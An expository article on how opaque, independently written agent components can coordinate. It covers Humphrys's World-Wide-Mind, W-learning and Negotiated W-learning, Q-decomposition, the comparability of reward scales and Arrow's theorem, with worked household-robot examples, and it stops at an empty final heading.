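# Cooperation between black-box agent components that cannot explain or inspect each other

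## What a black-box component hides, and what others may still know

Some software systems are built by combining programs that other people wrote at different times. A component is a program that takes in observations and returns actions or messages, and that was written without regard to the programs it would later work with. It is a black box when outsiders can observe its outputs but not its code, goals or internal state. Engineers usually combine programs by agreeing in advance on who does what, or by reading each other's code. With black boxes, neither may be possible, and how much the components can still coordinate depends on what information they lack about each other.

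### The World-Wide-Mind

*The World-Wide-Mind* (Humphrys, 2001), from Dublin City University, describes an unusually pure form of the case. It proposed that AI researchers leave their programs running on their own web servers, where anyone on the Internet could call them. A world server would hold a simulated or robotic world and a body in it. On request, it would return the current state *x* as the body senses it, and when it received an action *a*, the body would perform it. A mind server would receive *x* and return *a*, using any method, and could keep a memory, plan or learn. An action-selection server would pass *x* to each mind server in a list and turn their proposals into a single action. This makes it an arbiter, a program that receives proposals from several components and decides which action the body performs.

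A client program runs a loop in which it gets the state *x* from the world, sends *x* to the mind, sends the resulting action *a* to the world, and sends the new state *y* to the mind. An action-selection server also returns an action for a state, so the client can use it exactly as it would a single mind, and an assembled "society" of minds can serve as one component of a larger society. Much of the assembly requires little insight. Someone who notices that server M1 does better in some situations and server M2 in the rest can write a one-rule wrapper that calls each where it does better, and may get a better mind than either without understanding how either works.

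Humphrys wanted such an undemanding scheme for several reasons. He thought AI was too big a problem for any single laboratory, so the work of many would have to be combined. He also thought the laboratories would never agree on how to divide the work, or even on what the pieces were, so their components would overlap and conflict. Even if a group did agree, its agreement would not hold for long, because users would soon combine its minds with newer ones. Humphrys and O'Leary (2002), in *Constructing complex minds through multiple authors*, added that AI researchers had blamed slow progress on too little speed, too few neurons and too little data, and that nobody had yet tried to fix "not enough authors". Owners would also keep the insides of their servers private, because they would want to protect their investment or sell access.

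The proposal is worth remembering for its claim that minds do not have to explain themselves. They are "hidden binaries on remote servers" and cannot know each other's goals or inner workings. Humphrys immediately qualified this by saying that some minds may know how others work and act accordingly, but that the scheme cannot in general require it. Opacity is therefore an assumption for the designer to make, and may not hold for every pair of components. A method based on this assumption has to work for the pair that knows least about each other, but it may still use better information where some exists.

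He expected critics to call this bad science, since nobody can replicate a result that depends on a secret service once its owner withdraws it. He answered that authors should explain their servers in some detail, but that people who combine servers should routinely ignore the explanations and judge by performance. He thought a doctrinaire neural-network researcher might be embarrassed to learn that an excellent server he had used for years was a symbolic program. This is a good answer about comparing algorithms but a weaker one about replication. For servers that a system could not do without, he suggested copying, buying or renting them.

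The project went through a series of prototypes, and students wrote the minds for some of them. Pendlebury, Humphrys and Walshe (2012), in *Massively Multi-Author Hybrid Artificial Intelligence*, presented one of the later ones. According to the project's own list, *World-Wide-Mind publications*, the idea was realised with the launch of the coding site Ancient Brain on 12 February 2018. The question has outlasted the architecture, because agents from different vendors now communicate through protocols such as Agent2Agent, and their owners have the same reasons to keep how they work private.

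### Code, goals and representation

Here, "hidden" can apply to a component's code, its goals or its representation, and one can be hidden without the others. The code is the instructions the program runs, together with any numbers it has learned. Its goals are the outcomes it works towards, or the measure by which it scores them. Its representation is how it encodes the world, that is, what it treats as an object, a category or a difference worth recording.

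A chess program's code may be secret even though everyone knows the program's goal. Conversely, anyone can download the weights of a published neural network, but the download doesn't include a description of what training has made the network pursue.

A component can keep its internal encoding private, but somebody has to know what form its inputs take and what its outputs mean. Humphrys allowed every server to define its own format for *x* and *a* and expected server authors to document it. He guessed that 99 percent of the combinations a user could choose would fail because the mind could make no sense of the world, but this did not trouble him because users would advertise only the combinations that worked. Humphrys and O'Leary hoped for "islands" of compatible minds and worlds around popular test problems. Even two minds that accept exactly the same *x* may divide it into categories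 that have no counterpart in each other, so a message about one mind's categories would be meaningless to the other.

This secrecy affects the arbiter first. A central question in *Distributing a Mind on the Internet* (Humphrys, 2001) is what information the action-selection server needs from the minds. If it receives only a list of proposed actions, it can do little more than pick the most popular one. If no two minds propose the same action, it can pick at random or give each mind control in turn, which Humphrys considered very crude. None of these methods takes into account that a decision may matter a great deal to one mind and hardly at all to another. Humphrys therefore proposed that each mind submit a number with its action, called the W-value, which estimates how much that mind loses if another mind's action is carried out instead.

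### Seven things a component may know

A program knows a fact, for present purposes, when its outputs can depend on that fact, whether its author built the fact in or the program learned it. At least seven kinds of knowledge bear on coordination:

1. Its own rewards. After acting, the component receives or computes a number that tells it how well things went by its own measure. Humphrys and O'Leary described a generic learning program that enters an unfamiliar world, finds out that there are *n* numbered states and *m* numbered actions, receives an occasional reward, and can attempt to learn what to do without any idea of what the world represents.
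2. The other's visible actions. Even these are not always available. In the World-Wide-Mind protocol the message that tells a mind it has lost may leave out the winning action, because the loser might not understand it.
3. A common scale of value, on which a 5 from one component means as much as a 5 from another.
4. A common language, in which both components connect the same signs with the same things.
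5. A convention: one of several equally good ways of coordinating, which works only because everyone expects it.
6. The other's goals, or at least its ranking of the outcomes.
7. The other's decision procedure, that is, how it gets from observations to an action. Access to the source code is the fullest form.

These are separate items rather than stages between ignorance and full transparency. Two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road may know each other's goals perfectly, since both want to avoid a collision, and still not know on which side to pass. Whoever wrote the wrapper described above can predict where M1 will do well and need not know what it is for. Components can share a language for describing every object in a room while their rewards remain incomparable, and they can send numbers on an agreed scale without sharing any words. Even source code may not provide all of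 these items. If a program consists of a long table of states and actions, its code shows exactly what it will do in each state but may reveal nothing about why.

Many philosophers hold that language rests on convention, so the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats language as a disputed case and gives simpler ones. People in the United States drive on the right, though the left would serve equally well. In David Hume's example, two men in a rowing boat must synchronise their strokes to move at all, and they do so without explicit agreement. If language does rest on convention, some conventions must arise before people have a language in which to agree on them. Bertrand Russell made this point by ridiculing the idea of a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" who meet and agree to call a cow a cow.

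Any of the seven items can also be known to only one component, or to both. A fact that both components know is mutual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* points out that mutual knowledge implies nothing about what either thinks the other knows. For example, every student may arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, while each supposes that nobody else has heard. Common knowledge also requires that each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. This is hard to achieve between black boxes because a component would need evidence about the other's internal state.

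The useful knowledge may also be outside the components. In Humphrys's scheme, a person can put that knowledge into the wrapper by writing a rule about which mind should win in which state, so the winning mind does not have to convince its competitors or the arbiter of anything.

### One body or several

Humphrys's scheme put several minds in one body to work on several problems, with goals that might conflict. He distinguished this from the two branches of distributed AI. In distributed problem solving, several minds in one body cooperate on the same problem. In multi-agent systems, each mind has its own body.

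When components share one body, only one action can go through at each step, so conflicts must be resolved before the body acts. The arbiter can do this without the components' consent. The components don't even have to be aware of each other, and Humphrys assumed that ordinary minds would not be, because each author had designed a mind to control the body alone. This causes a problem for components that learn. Suppose a mind proposes *a*, the arbiter lets another mind's action through, and the world moves to state *y*. Unless the mind is told that its action was not carried out, it will wrongly record that *a* leads to *y*. The protocol therefore includes a message that reports whether the body carried out the mind's action.

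When every agent has its own body, every agent's action takes effect, and the outcome depends on the combination. If two robots share a laboratory, each treats the other as part of the state *x*, like any other object in the room. There is no arbiter unless the agents or their owners accept one, and even then an agent can ignore the arbiter's recommendation if it does better that way. Each agent must then choose the best action given what the others will do, while the others are making the same kind of choice.

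Whether two programs serve as each other's world or share a body depends on how they are arranged. Humphrys pointed out that a client could feed the output of each of two chat programs to the other as input, making each mind the other's world. The same two programs would share a body if they were placed behind an action-selection server.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory provides terms for describing agents with separate bodies. A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. These numbers represent the player's preferences, which need not be about money or self-interest. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can increase its payoff by changing only its own strategy.

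In a coordination game, the players do well if their choices match. The following example is from *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995), with the actions relabelled. Row chooses a row, Column chooses a column, and each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

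Both matching cells are equilibria. If one player switches alone from B and B, that player's payoff falls from 1 to 0, even though both players would prefer A and A. If the two matching cells had the same payoffs, the game would be the drivers' problem, and the players could use a convention to choose a cell, since the payoffs would give them no reason to prefer either one.

According to Aumann and Brandenburger, players need to know less about each other to be in equilibrium than economists had often assumed. If each player is rational, in the sense of maximising its expected payoff given its beliefs, and knows its own payoffs and the others' choices, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each has chosen its best reply to what the others in fact do. Nobody has to know the others' payoffs, or that the others are rational. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, both players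 of the game above choose B, and each knows that the other will. They are in equilibrium even though Row thinks there is an even chance that Column is unsure what she will choose and is playing B against his own interest.

A component that can reliably predict what another will do can respond well without knowing why the other does it. But the example ends in the poorer of the two equilibria, and the condition assumes foresight that components lack when they first meet. The conditions are more demanding when players have only probabilities for each other's choices, which Aumann and Brandenburger call conjectures. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if the payoffs, both players' rationality and the conjectures themselves are mutual knowledge. With three or more, the result also assumes common knowledge of the conjectures and a common prior, meaning that any differences between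 the players' probabilities come only from differences in their information. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can also "blunder" into an equilibrium while knowing very little, so programs might reach one by trial and error.

The prisoner's dilemma poses a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates it with two people and two caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each must decide whether to hand over a cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Any payoffs will do in which defecting alone is best, mutual cooperation next, mutual defection third, and cooperating alone worst, for instance these:

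| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, and the same holds for Column, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defection is better, and the payoffs don't need a common scale because Row's are never compared with Column's. Two black boxes that know nothing about each other can therefore reason their way to mutual defection.

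With a small change in the payoffs, Column needs to know more about Row. If Column receives 2 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so its choice depends on what it expects Row to do. If it knows Row's ranking of the outcomes and knows that Row is rational, it can infer that Row will defect, so it defects too. Without that knowledge, Column cannot determine its best choice from its own payoffs.

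The two tables therefore call for different remedies. In the coordination game, a believable announcement that Row will play A is enough, because Column then wants to play A too. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Row believably announces that it will cooperate, Column still gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so better information about Row's move doesn't help. Column has a reason to cooperate only if its choice can affect what Row does. This is possible when they play repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, or when Row's program can read Column's before acting.

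## Choosing between components by what each would lose

An arbiter that receives only a list of proposed actions cannot tell how much each component would lose if its proposal were rejected. A household robot might have a cleaning component that proposes vacuuming and a fire-watch component that proposes patrolling the house. A majority vote between them would end in a tie. The owner could break the tie by installing a second copy of the cleaning component, but then the robot would vacuum whenever cleaning proposed it, even in a house full of smoke. Choosing at random or taking turns would give fire watch control half the time, whether or not there was smoke.

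In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) compared turn-taking with the way an operating system shares a processor among programs. The operating system treats every program's wait as equally harmful and does not account for a program that benefits from another's turn.

An arbiter can do more with a bare list of actions if it has a reward of its own. In Hierarchical Q-learning, a method by Lin that Humphrys tested, the arbiter tries out the components and uses a score for the whole robot to learn which one to obey in each state. Somebody has to write that score, and the arbiter has to sense everything that any of the components senses. Humphrys asked whether a much simpler arbiter would do if each component sent its action along with a W-value, its estimated loss if another component is obeyed instead.

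### Q-values and W-values

W-values come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In Q-learning, a method that Watkins introduced in 1989, component *i* keeps a Q-value, Q_i(x, a), for every state *x* and action *a*. This is its estimate of the long-run reward, by its own measure, of taking *a* in *x* and following its own best policy afterwards. When the body performs *a* in *x*, the component receives a reward r_i, observes the new state *y*, and adjusts its estimate:

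Q_i(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(x, a) + α [r_i + γ max_b Q_i(y, b)]

The learning rate α determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new sample. max_b Q_i(y, b) is the value of the best action *b* in the new state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Humphrys set it at 0.6, so a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 3.6. The estimates converge on the true values if the world has a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and if the component keeps a separate entry for each pair of state and action and tries every pair often enough.

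A program that controls a body alone needs Q-values only to find its best action. Humphrys's point was that the numbers also show how much the program would lose by doing something else. Suppose the two household components have learned these values for the present state:

| | Vacuum | Patrol | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Fire watch | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The arbiter could obey the component with the highest Q-value. Cleaning would then win by 10 to 6, and the robot would vacuum. Fire watch would get nothing, although a patrol would have been almost as good for cleaning.

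Increasing fire watch's rewards does not fix this rule. Suppose that in another room the positions are reversed: fire watch values one action at 10 and a second at 8, while cleaning values them at 0 and 6. The second action is the better compromise there, as patrol is in the first room. The owner would have to multiply fire watch's values by more than 10/6 for patrol to win in the first room, but by less than 6/10 for the second action to win in the other, so no single multiplier works in both.

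The arbiter could instead compare how much is at stake for each component, measured as the gap in value between its best and worst actions. That gap is 10 for cleaning and 6 for fire watch, so the robot still vacuums. Cleaning's gap is so large because docking would be worth nothing to it, but no component has proposed docking.

The more useful number is how much a component loses when the robot takes the action another component actually proposes. If the robot patrols, as fire watch proposes, cleaning loses 10 − 8 = 2. If the robot vacuums, as cleaning proposes, fire watch loses 6 − 0 = 6. The robot patrols because that causes the smaller loss. This assumes that the two components' losses are comparable.

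### How W-learning works

W-learning is Humphrys's method for letting components find out these losses by experience. Each component keeps a W-value, W_i(x), for each state. Normally it has learned its Q-values beforehand. At each time step:

1. Each component *i* observes *x* and proposes a_i, the action with its highest Q-value, together with W_i(x).
2. The arbiter finds the component *k* with the highest W-value and carries out a_k.
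3. The world moves to a new state *y*, and each component receives its own reward r_i.
4. Every component except *k* updates its W-value:

W_i(x) ← (1 − α) W_i(x) + α [Q_i(x, a_i) − (r_i + γ max_b Q_i(y, b))]

The first term in the square brackets is what component *i* expected if the body took its preferred action. The second is what it got, which is the immediate reward plus the future reward it expects from the new state. The difference is one sample of the component's loss. If α takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the W-value is the average of the samples so far.

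In the household example, suppose both W-values start at zero and the arbiter happens to pick cleaning, so the robot vacuums. Fire watch's expected value was 6 and the outcome was worth 0 to it, so its W-value becomes 6. The next time the same state occurs, fire watch has the higher W-value and the robot patrols. Cleaning's expected value was 10 and the outcome was worth 8 to it, so its W-value becomes 2. Because this is lower than fire watch's 6, the robot patrols in this state from then on.

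The update does not mention a_k. Fire watch can therefore learn that it loses 6 without representing vacuuming or knowing what vacuuming is worth. It needs to know its own rewards, the states it senses, what it proposed and whether the body carried out its proposal. Humphrys considered withholding even whether the proposal was carried out, but found no satisfactory way, because the winner must follow a different rule from the others. The arbiter needs even less information about the components, since it only compares numbers. Humphrys could therefore suggest, in the World-Wide-Mind proposal, a generic action-selection server that would work for any list of minds.

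A component's W-value may be low because the state hardly matters to it or because another component is already doing something that helps it, and the calculation is the same in both cases. The value can even be negative, as it was in Humphrys's small Ant World simulation. One component earned a reward when the ant picked up food. It could sense food and whether the ant was carrying any, but it could not sense the nest. Once the ant had a piece, the component could earn nothing more until the ant dropped the piece at the nest. Another component, rewarded for reaching the nest, took the ant there. The food component did better under the nest component's control than it expected from its own proposals, so its W-values became negative while the ant was carrying food. The nest component then took control until the ant had dropped the food, after which the food component took control again. Together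 they foraged without either having any information about the other's goal.

### Why the winner keeps its W-value

When the winner's W-value stays fixed, the other components' values converge on the average losses that the winner causes them, and the contest ends if none of those exceeds the winner's value. If the winner updated its value too, its sampled losses would average zero, because the body does what it proposed and the results on average match what it predicted. Its value would fall until another component overtook it, then the new leader's value would fall in the same way, and the lead would keep changing forever. Humphrys also rejected two simpler schemes. If components raise their W-values whenever the body does not obey them, the values grow without limit, and if the winner lowers its value whenever the body obeys it, the lead changes endlessly.

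The contest has to end because the leading W-value rises each time the lead changes. If each component learns its loss exactly and at once, a new leader's W-value is the largest loss that the previous leader caused to any component. With *n* components there are only *n* such largest losses, one for each possible leader. The rising W-value cannot take any of them twice, so the contest ends within *n* steps. Real samples vary, which can lengthen the contest, but with enough samples the outcome depends on the averages.

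With a fixed value, nothing corrects the mistake if a component takes the lead because its W-value started too high or because it had one unusually bad sample. To prevent the first problem, Humphrys proposed starting all W-values at or below zero. For the second, he proposed that the arbiter choose partly at random at first, favoring components with higher W-values, and reduce the randomness over time. Each component then collects several samples of its losses before any can lead permanently.

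A harder problem arises when components represent the world differently. Suppose fire watch senses only the direction of smoke. When there is smoke to the east, fire watch loses nothing from cleaning's action if the dirt is also to the east, but loses 6 if the dirt is to the west. It cannot distinguish the two cases, so if they are equally common, its single W-value settles at the average, 3. When the dirt is to the west, cleaning could then win with a W-value of 4, even though fire watch has more to lose. Humphrys called this a crude form of competition. Components could learn a separate W-value for every combination of everything that any of them senses, but there are usually far too many combinations to store. Components may also lack access to the full combination if their developers keep the representations private.

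### Copies and newcomers

Instead of comparing losses, an arbiter could add up every component's value for each action and choose the action with the highest total. In the original household, an arbiter using this sum rule also chooses patrol, which totals 14 against 10 for vacuum and 5 for dock. If the owner installs *n* copies of cleaning, vacuum totals 10*n* and patrol totals 8*n* + 6, so the two tie at *n* = 3 and the arbiter chooses vacuum from *n* = 4.

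With W-learning, fire watch still loses 6 if the robot vacuums, and each copy of cleaning still loses 2 if the robot patrols, so the robot patrols no matter how many copies there are. This helps on an open network, where an author could otherwise gain influence by listing the same server several times.

Humphrys also distrusted the sum rule because it lets a large enough group of components with mild preferences outvote one that will lose its goal for good unless the body obeys it now. He expected such emergencies to affect one component at a time, so rescuing it would seldom do much harm to the rest.

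This does not always hold. If the copies of cleaning stood for a hundred people who each wanted a clean room, each would lose 2 from a patrol, or 200 in total, while fire watch would lose only 6 without one. W-learning would still choose the patrol. Neither W-learning nor the sum rule distinguishes duplicates from separate interests. W-learning ignores how many components share a loss, while the sum rule counts every one. Humphrys did not test the sum rule, so his case against it rests on examples like these.

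A newcomer can cause a different problem for W-learning. Suppose the owner adds a battery component to the original two, with values of 2 for vacuum, 1 for patrol and 4 for dock. It proposes docking. The losses are now:

| | If the robot vacuums | If it patrols | If it docks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning loses | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Fire watch loses | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Battery loses | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Worst loss | 6 | 3 | 10 |

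Patrol has the smallest worst loss. Whether the robot patrols, however, depends on which component happens to lead first. Suppose again that components learn their exact losses at once, and that the first leader has a W-value of zero:

- If cleaning leads first, fire watch loses 6 and takes the lead. The others then lose only 2 and 3, so fire watch keeps it and the robot patrols.
- If fire watch leads first, cleaning loses 2 and battery loses 3, so battery takes the lead. The robot docks, cleaning loses 10 and takes the lead with a W-value of 10. Fire watch now loses 6, which is too little to displace cleaning, and the robot vacuums.
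- If battery leads first, cleaning loses 10 and takes the lead at once. The robot vacuums.

In the last two cases, cleaning wins with a W-value of 10, which it acquired while the robot was docking. The winner does not update its W-value, so the value stays at 10 even though the robot no longer docks. The contest therefore stops at an action with a worst loss of 6, although another available action had a worst loss of 3. Humphrys acknowledged that the contest can stop at such a local optimum. He expected the version with gradually declining randomness to find the better action more often, but did not test this.

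### Negotiated W-learning

W-learning takes time because components learn what they lose only when another component's action is carried out. If they recognise one another's actions, they can skip this sampling. Fire watch already has a Q-value of 0 for vacuuming, so once the arbiter reports that cleaning proposes to vacuum, fire watch can calculate its loss of 6 before the robot moves.

Negotiated W-learning settles the contest within one time step by comparing what each component would lose. The arbiter starts with a random leader whose W-value is zero. It announces the leader's action, a_k, and every other component i replies with its loss, Q_i(x, a_i) − Q_i(x, a_k), if a_k is taken instead of its own preferred action, a_i. If the largest reply exceeds the leader's W-value, the component that sent it becomes the leader with that value, and another round begins. Otherwise the body carries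 out the leader's action. The contest lasts at most n + 1 rounds: one for the first leader, one for each of the other n − 1 components, and one for the first leader again, now with a W-value above zero.

Components store no W-values between time steps. The method also reduces the problems caused by different representations, because each component replies about the actual situation rather than an average over situations that look alike to it. However, every component must have a value for every action that another may propose. Humphrys thought a component might treat an unknown action as doing nothing, but warned that this would be unwise without observing the action's effects.

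The random start remains a problem. If each of the three household components is equally likely to lead first, the robot patrols a third of the time and vacuums the rest. Extra copies of the cleaning component then do have an effect, but strangely, they make a patrol more likely, because the robot patrols when a cleaning component leads first. With four copies, the chance of a patrol rises to two thirds.

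Humphrys recognised that negotiation is unnecessary when components share the same actions. The arbiter can then collect the whole table of losses and choose the action with the smallest worst loss:

min_a max_i [Q_i(x, a_i) − Q_i(x, a)]

In the household this gives patrol every time. It can also find a compromise that no component has proposed. Suppose the robot could sweep slowly past the kitchen, and this was worth 9 to cleaning, 5 to fire watch and 3 to battery. No component would choose it first, but none would lose more than 1. W-learning and Negotiated W-learning would both fail to find this action because they consider only proposed actions. Humphrys expected this direct calculation to be the best method, but did not test it either.

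### The House Robot experiments

He did test several of the others, in a simulated house on a 15-by-15 grid. People walked through and dropped dirt, and fires started at random and grew. The robot had to pick up dirt, return to its base to empty its bag, put out fires, follow strangers and keep out of the family's way. It could see only a short distance, and walls blocked its view of everything except smoke. Its overall score rose by 5 points for putting out a fire and by 1 for picking up dirt. The score fell by 1 point for getting in the family's way, and by smaller amounts for every step on which a fire burned or a stranger went unwatched.

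The W-learning robots had eight components, each with a simple reward of its own. One earned a reward for picking up dirt, another for putting out a fire, another for keeping a stranger in view. Each sensed only what its own reward depended on. Humphrys reported the best score he found for each method:

| Method | Points per 100 steps | Values to store or approximate | Must components recognise each other's actions? |
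|---|---|---|---|
| One Q-learner using the overall score | 6.285 | 10,800,000 | Has only one component |
| Hand-written program with strict priorities | 8.612 | None | Has only one component |
| W-learning, with W-values for what each component senses | 13.446 | 1,600 | No |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.641 | 9,601,440 | No |
| W-learning, with W-values for the full state | 14.871 | 9,601,440 | No |
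| Obeying the highest Q-value | 15.313 | 1,440 | No |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 | 1,440 | Yes |

Negotiation was also quick. Contests averaged 2.3 rounds over about 40,000 time steps, although with eight components a contest could have taken nine. About 68 percent of contests took two rounds, 30 percent took three, and none took more than five.

The components divided the work without information about each other's goals. In the simplest W-learning robot, one component earned a reward for identifying people and another for watching strangers. The watching component approached unidentified people anyway, in case they were strangers. In seven of the eight directions in which a person could appear, the identifying component developed a negative W-value and left the approach to the watching component, while in the eighth the roles were reversed.

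The single Q-learner scored low even though it learned directly from the measure that Humphrys used to compare the methods. With unlimited time and a table entry for every pair of state and action, no method could have beaten it. But there were 10.8 million pairs, so Humphrys used neural networks to estimate the values from a limited number of examples. He thought that small or infrequent rewards got lost in these estimates.

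The crude rule of obeying the highest Q-value beat both versions of plain W-learning, which is more awkward for the argument about losses. Humphrys argued that this house offered few opportunities for compromise. Most actions were movements, and two actions that were almost equally good for one component usually went in similar directions, so they seldom differed much for another component. He also thought he had handicapped the full-state version by training it with random winners, because each W-value then measured the average loss under all the other components rather than the loss under the eventual leader. Both explanations are plausible, but he did not run experiments to confirm them.

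The table compares single best scores in one world that Humphrys designed. For the last version of W-learning and the other three methods that did not learn from the overall score, he searched for good sizes for the eight rewards. He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best candidates, and ran it with 60 candidates over 30 generations, judging them by the overall score. The components did not receive that score, but Humphrys needed it to set their rewards. The two methods that learned from the score had no such search, and Hierarchical Q-learning ran with only five components. Humphrys called the results inconclusive about which method was best. They show that a group of simple components, each without information about the others' goals, could do well once someone had balanced their rewards.

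### Values that assume future control

All these methods rely on Q-values that a component learned as if it would stay in control. Suppose fire watch would earn 10 for reaching the kitchen, which takes three steps. With γ at 0.6, its Q-value for the first step is 3.6. If cleaning takes over after that step and turns the robot round, fire watch earns nothing, because the value it competed on depended on taking the next two steps as well.

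Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that an arbiter that adds up separately learned Q-values can choose badly for the group as a whole. Humphrys had already noticed the difficulty in his thesis. Suppose one component is a single step from a reward of 10. It values its own action at 10 and a delay at 6, since it could still collect the reward on the next step. Three others are three steps from rewards of 10, and all prefer a different action, which they value at 3.6 each against 2.16 for waiting. The totals are 16.48 for the first component's action and 16.8 for the other, so the arbiter chooses the other action and misses the reward one step away. If this happens whenever a component gets close to its goal, the robot will dither and never collect anything.

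W-learning would choose the first component's action in this example, because that component's loss of 4 exceeds the others' losses of 1.44. But W-values come from the same optimistic Q-values, so a component can still win control in a state because of a reward it won't stay in control long enough to collect.

Russell and Zimdars kept the sum rule and changed how the components learn. In their method, Q-decomposition, each component reports its Q-values for all the actions, and the arbiter picks the action with the highest sum. The components learn these values with Sarsa. Q-learning updates towards r_i + γ max_b Q_i(y, b), but Sarsa updates towards r_i + γ Q_i(y, b), where *b* is the action the arbiter actually chooses in *y*. If the arbiter always turns the robot round after one step towards the kitchen, fire watch's value for that step falls to zero. Russell and Zimdars showed that with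 Sarsa the components' values lead to the policy that maximises the sum of all the components' rewards.

This method suits a designer who has divided one overall reward among several components. It works less well for components written by strangers. Four copies of a cleaning component still count four times, and each component must recognise every action and learn which one the arbiter chose. In W-learning, a component can learn its Q-values once and relearn only its W-values when the others change. With Sarsa, adding or removing one component can change what the arbiter does later, which can make every other component's Q-values out of date. An owner who often swaps components would then have to let all of them keep learning, which is impossible for a component whose author fixed its values before releasing it.

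## Comparing values across components and keeping reports honest

Choosing by the largest loss assumes that the components measure loss in the same unit. In the household, cleaning loses 2 if the robot patrols and fire watch loses 6 if the robot vacuums, so the robot patrols. Suppose cleaning's author had made every reward four times as large. Cleaning's Q-values would be 40 for vacuuming, 32 for patrolling and 0 for docking. It would still rank the actions in the same order, and it would behave the same if it controlled the robot alone. But its loss from a patrol would be 8, more than fire watch's 6, so the robot would vacuum.

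An author can also shift the zero point of a component's Q-values. Giving the component a bonus *d* at every step, whatever happens, raises all its Q-values by d/(1 − γ), which is 2.5*d* when γ is 0.6. This shift cancels out of the losses because they are differences between Q-values. Comparing losses therefore requires only a common unit, while obeying the component with the highest Q-value also requires a common zero. In Humphrys's House Robot, the genetic search supplied the unit by adjusting the rewards until the whole robot scored well, but components written by strangers have not been through such a search together.

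### Rescaling the values

The arbiter could try to remove the unit by arithmetic. Humphrys, in *An abstract decentralised model of mind*, a chapter of his thesis, considered measuring how many standard deviations a component's best Q-value lies above the average of its Q-values in that state. Multiplying all the values by four leaves this number unchanged. In the household example it is 0.93 for cleaning and 0.89 for fire watch, so the robot vacuums. But with only two actions, as Humphrys also noticed, the better one is always exactly one standard deviation above the average unless the two are equal, so a component that has little at stake competes as strongly as one that faces disaster.

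Dividing each loss by the gap between the component's best and worst values can let an action that no component proposed change the robot's choice. Cleaning's loss becomes 2/10, or 0.2, and fire watch's becomes 6/6, or 1, so the robot patrols. Suppose the robot then gains a new action, leaving the house, which cleaning values at 0 and fire watch at −54. Fire watch's gap grows to 60 and its loss shrinks to 0.1, so the robot vacuums, even though neither component has changed its values for the other actions.

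The arbiter could instead use the best and worst values over all states, so that emergencies count for more than minor matters. This would assume that the full range of outcomes is equally important to every component. An owner may accept that assumption, but observing the components cannot confirm it, because a component that controls a body alone acts the same way whatever unit its values are measured in.

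### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that any such conversion made sense for people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he thought that even if we could measure the strength of each person's preferences, nothing would tell us how strong one preference must be to outweigh somebody else's opposite preference. He therefore asked what a group can do with rankings alone, and set five conditions. For an arbiter that ranks actions on behalf of its components, they are:

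- Universal domain: the arbiter can handle any combination of rankings.
- Ordering: it always produces a complete ranking without cycles, though possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every component ranks A above B, so does the arbiter.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the arbiter's ranking of A against B depends only on how the components rank those two, not on where they place C.
- Non-dictatorship: no component gets its way on every pair of actions whatever the others prefer.

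Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two alternatives. Majority voting, for example, fails in the household with a battery component. Cleaning ranks the actions vacuum, patrol, dock. Fire watch ranks them patrol, dock, vacuum, and battery ranks them dock, vacuum, patrol. Vacuum beats patrol, patrol beats dock, and dock beats vacuum, each by two votes to one. Majority voting meets Arrow's other conditions, but here it produces a cycle. If the arbiter puts two actions to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the action.

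*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes how Bhat, Isbell and Mateas applied the theorem in 2006 to learning components that share a body. Their version concerns the choice of an action and adds scale invariance, meaning that multiplying any component's Q-values by a constant should not change the choice. With three or more actions, no method of choosing can satisfy scale invariance, universality, unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship together.

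Q-values don't help here, even though they contain more than a ranking. Moving from patrol to dock lowers cleaning's value four times as much as moving from vacuum to patrol, and that ratio stays the same under any change of unit. But under the independence condition, the arbiter can't use the ratio to compare vacuum with patrol. It may look only at cleaning's values for those two actions, 10 and 8. If cleaning's unit and zero are both arbitrary, those values could equally be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999, so the arbiter can learn from them only that cleaning prefers vacuuming, which a ranking would already show.

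The argument also depends on each component's zero being arbitrary. If zero had a definite meaning for each component and no value were negative, the arbiter could multiply the values instead of adding them. Patrol would score 8 × 6 = 48 and the other two actions 0. Making cleaning's values four times as large would multiply every score by four, so the choice would stay the same. But if an author gave fire watch a bonus of 12 at every step, its values would rise to 30, 36 and 35, and vacuum would score 300 against 288 for patrol. Multiplying would therefore remove the need for a common unit, but the designer would have to know what each author meant by zero.

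### Which condition to give up

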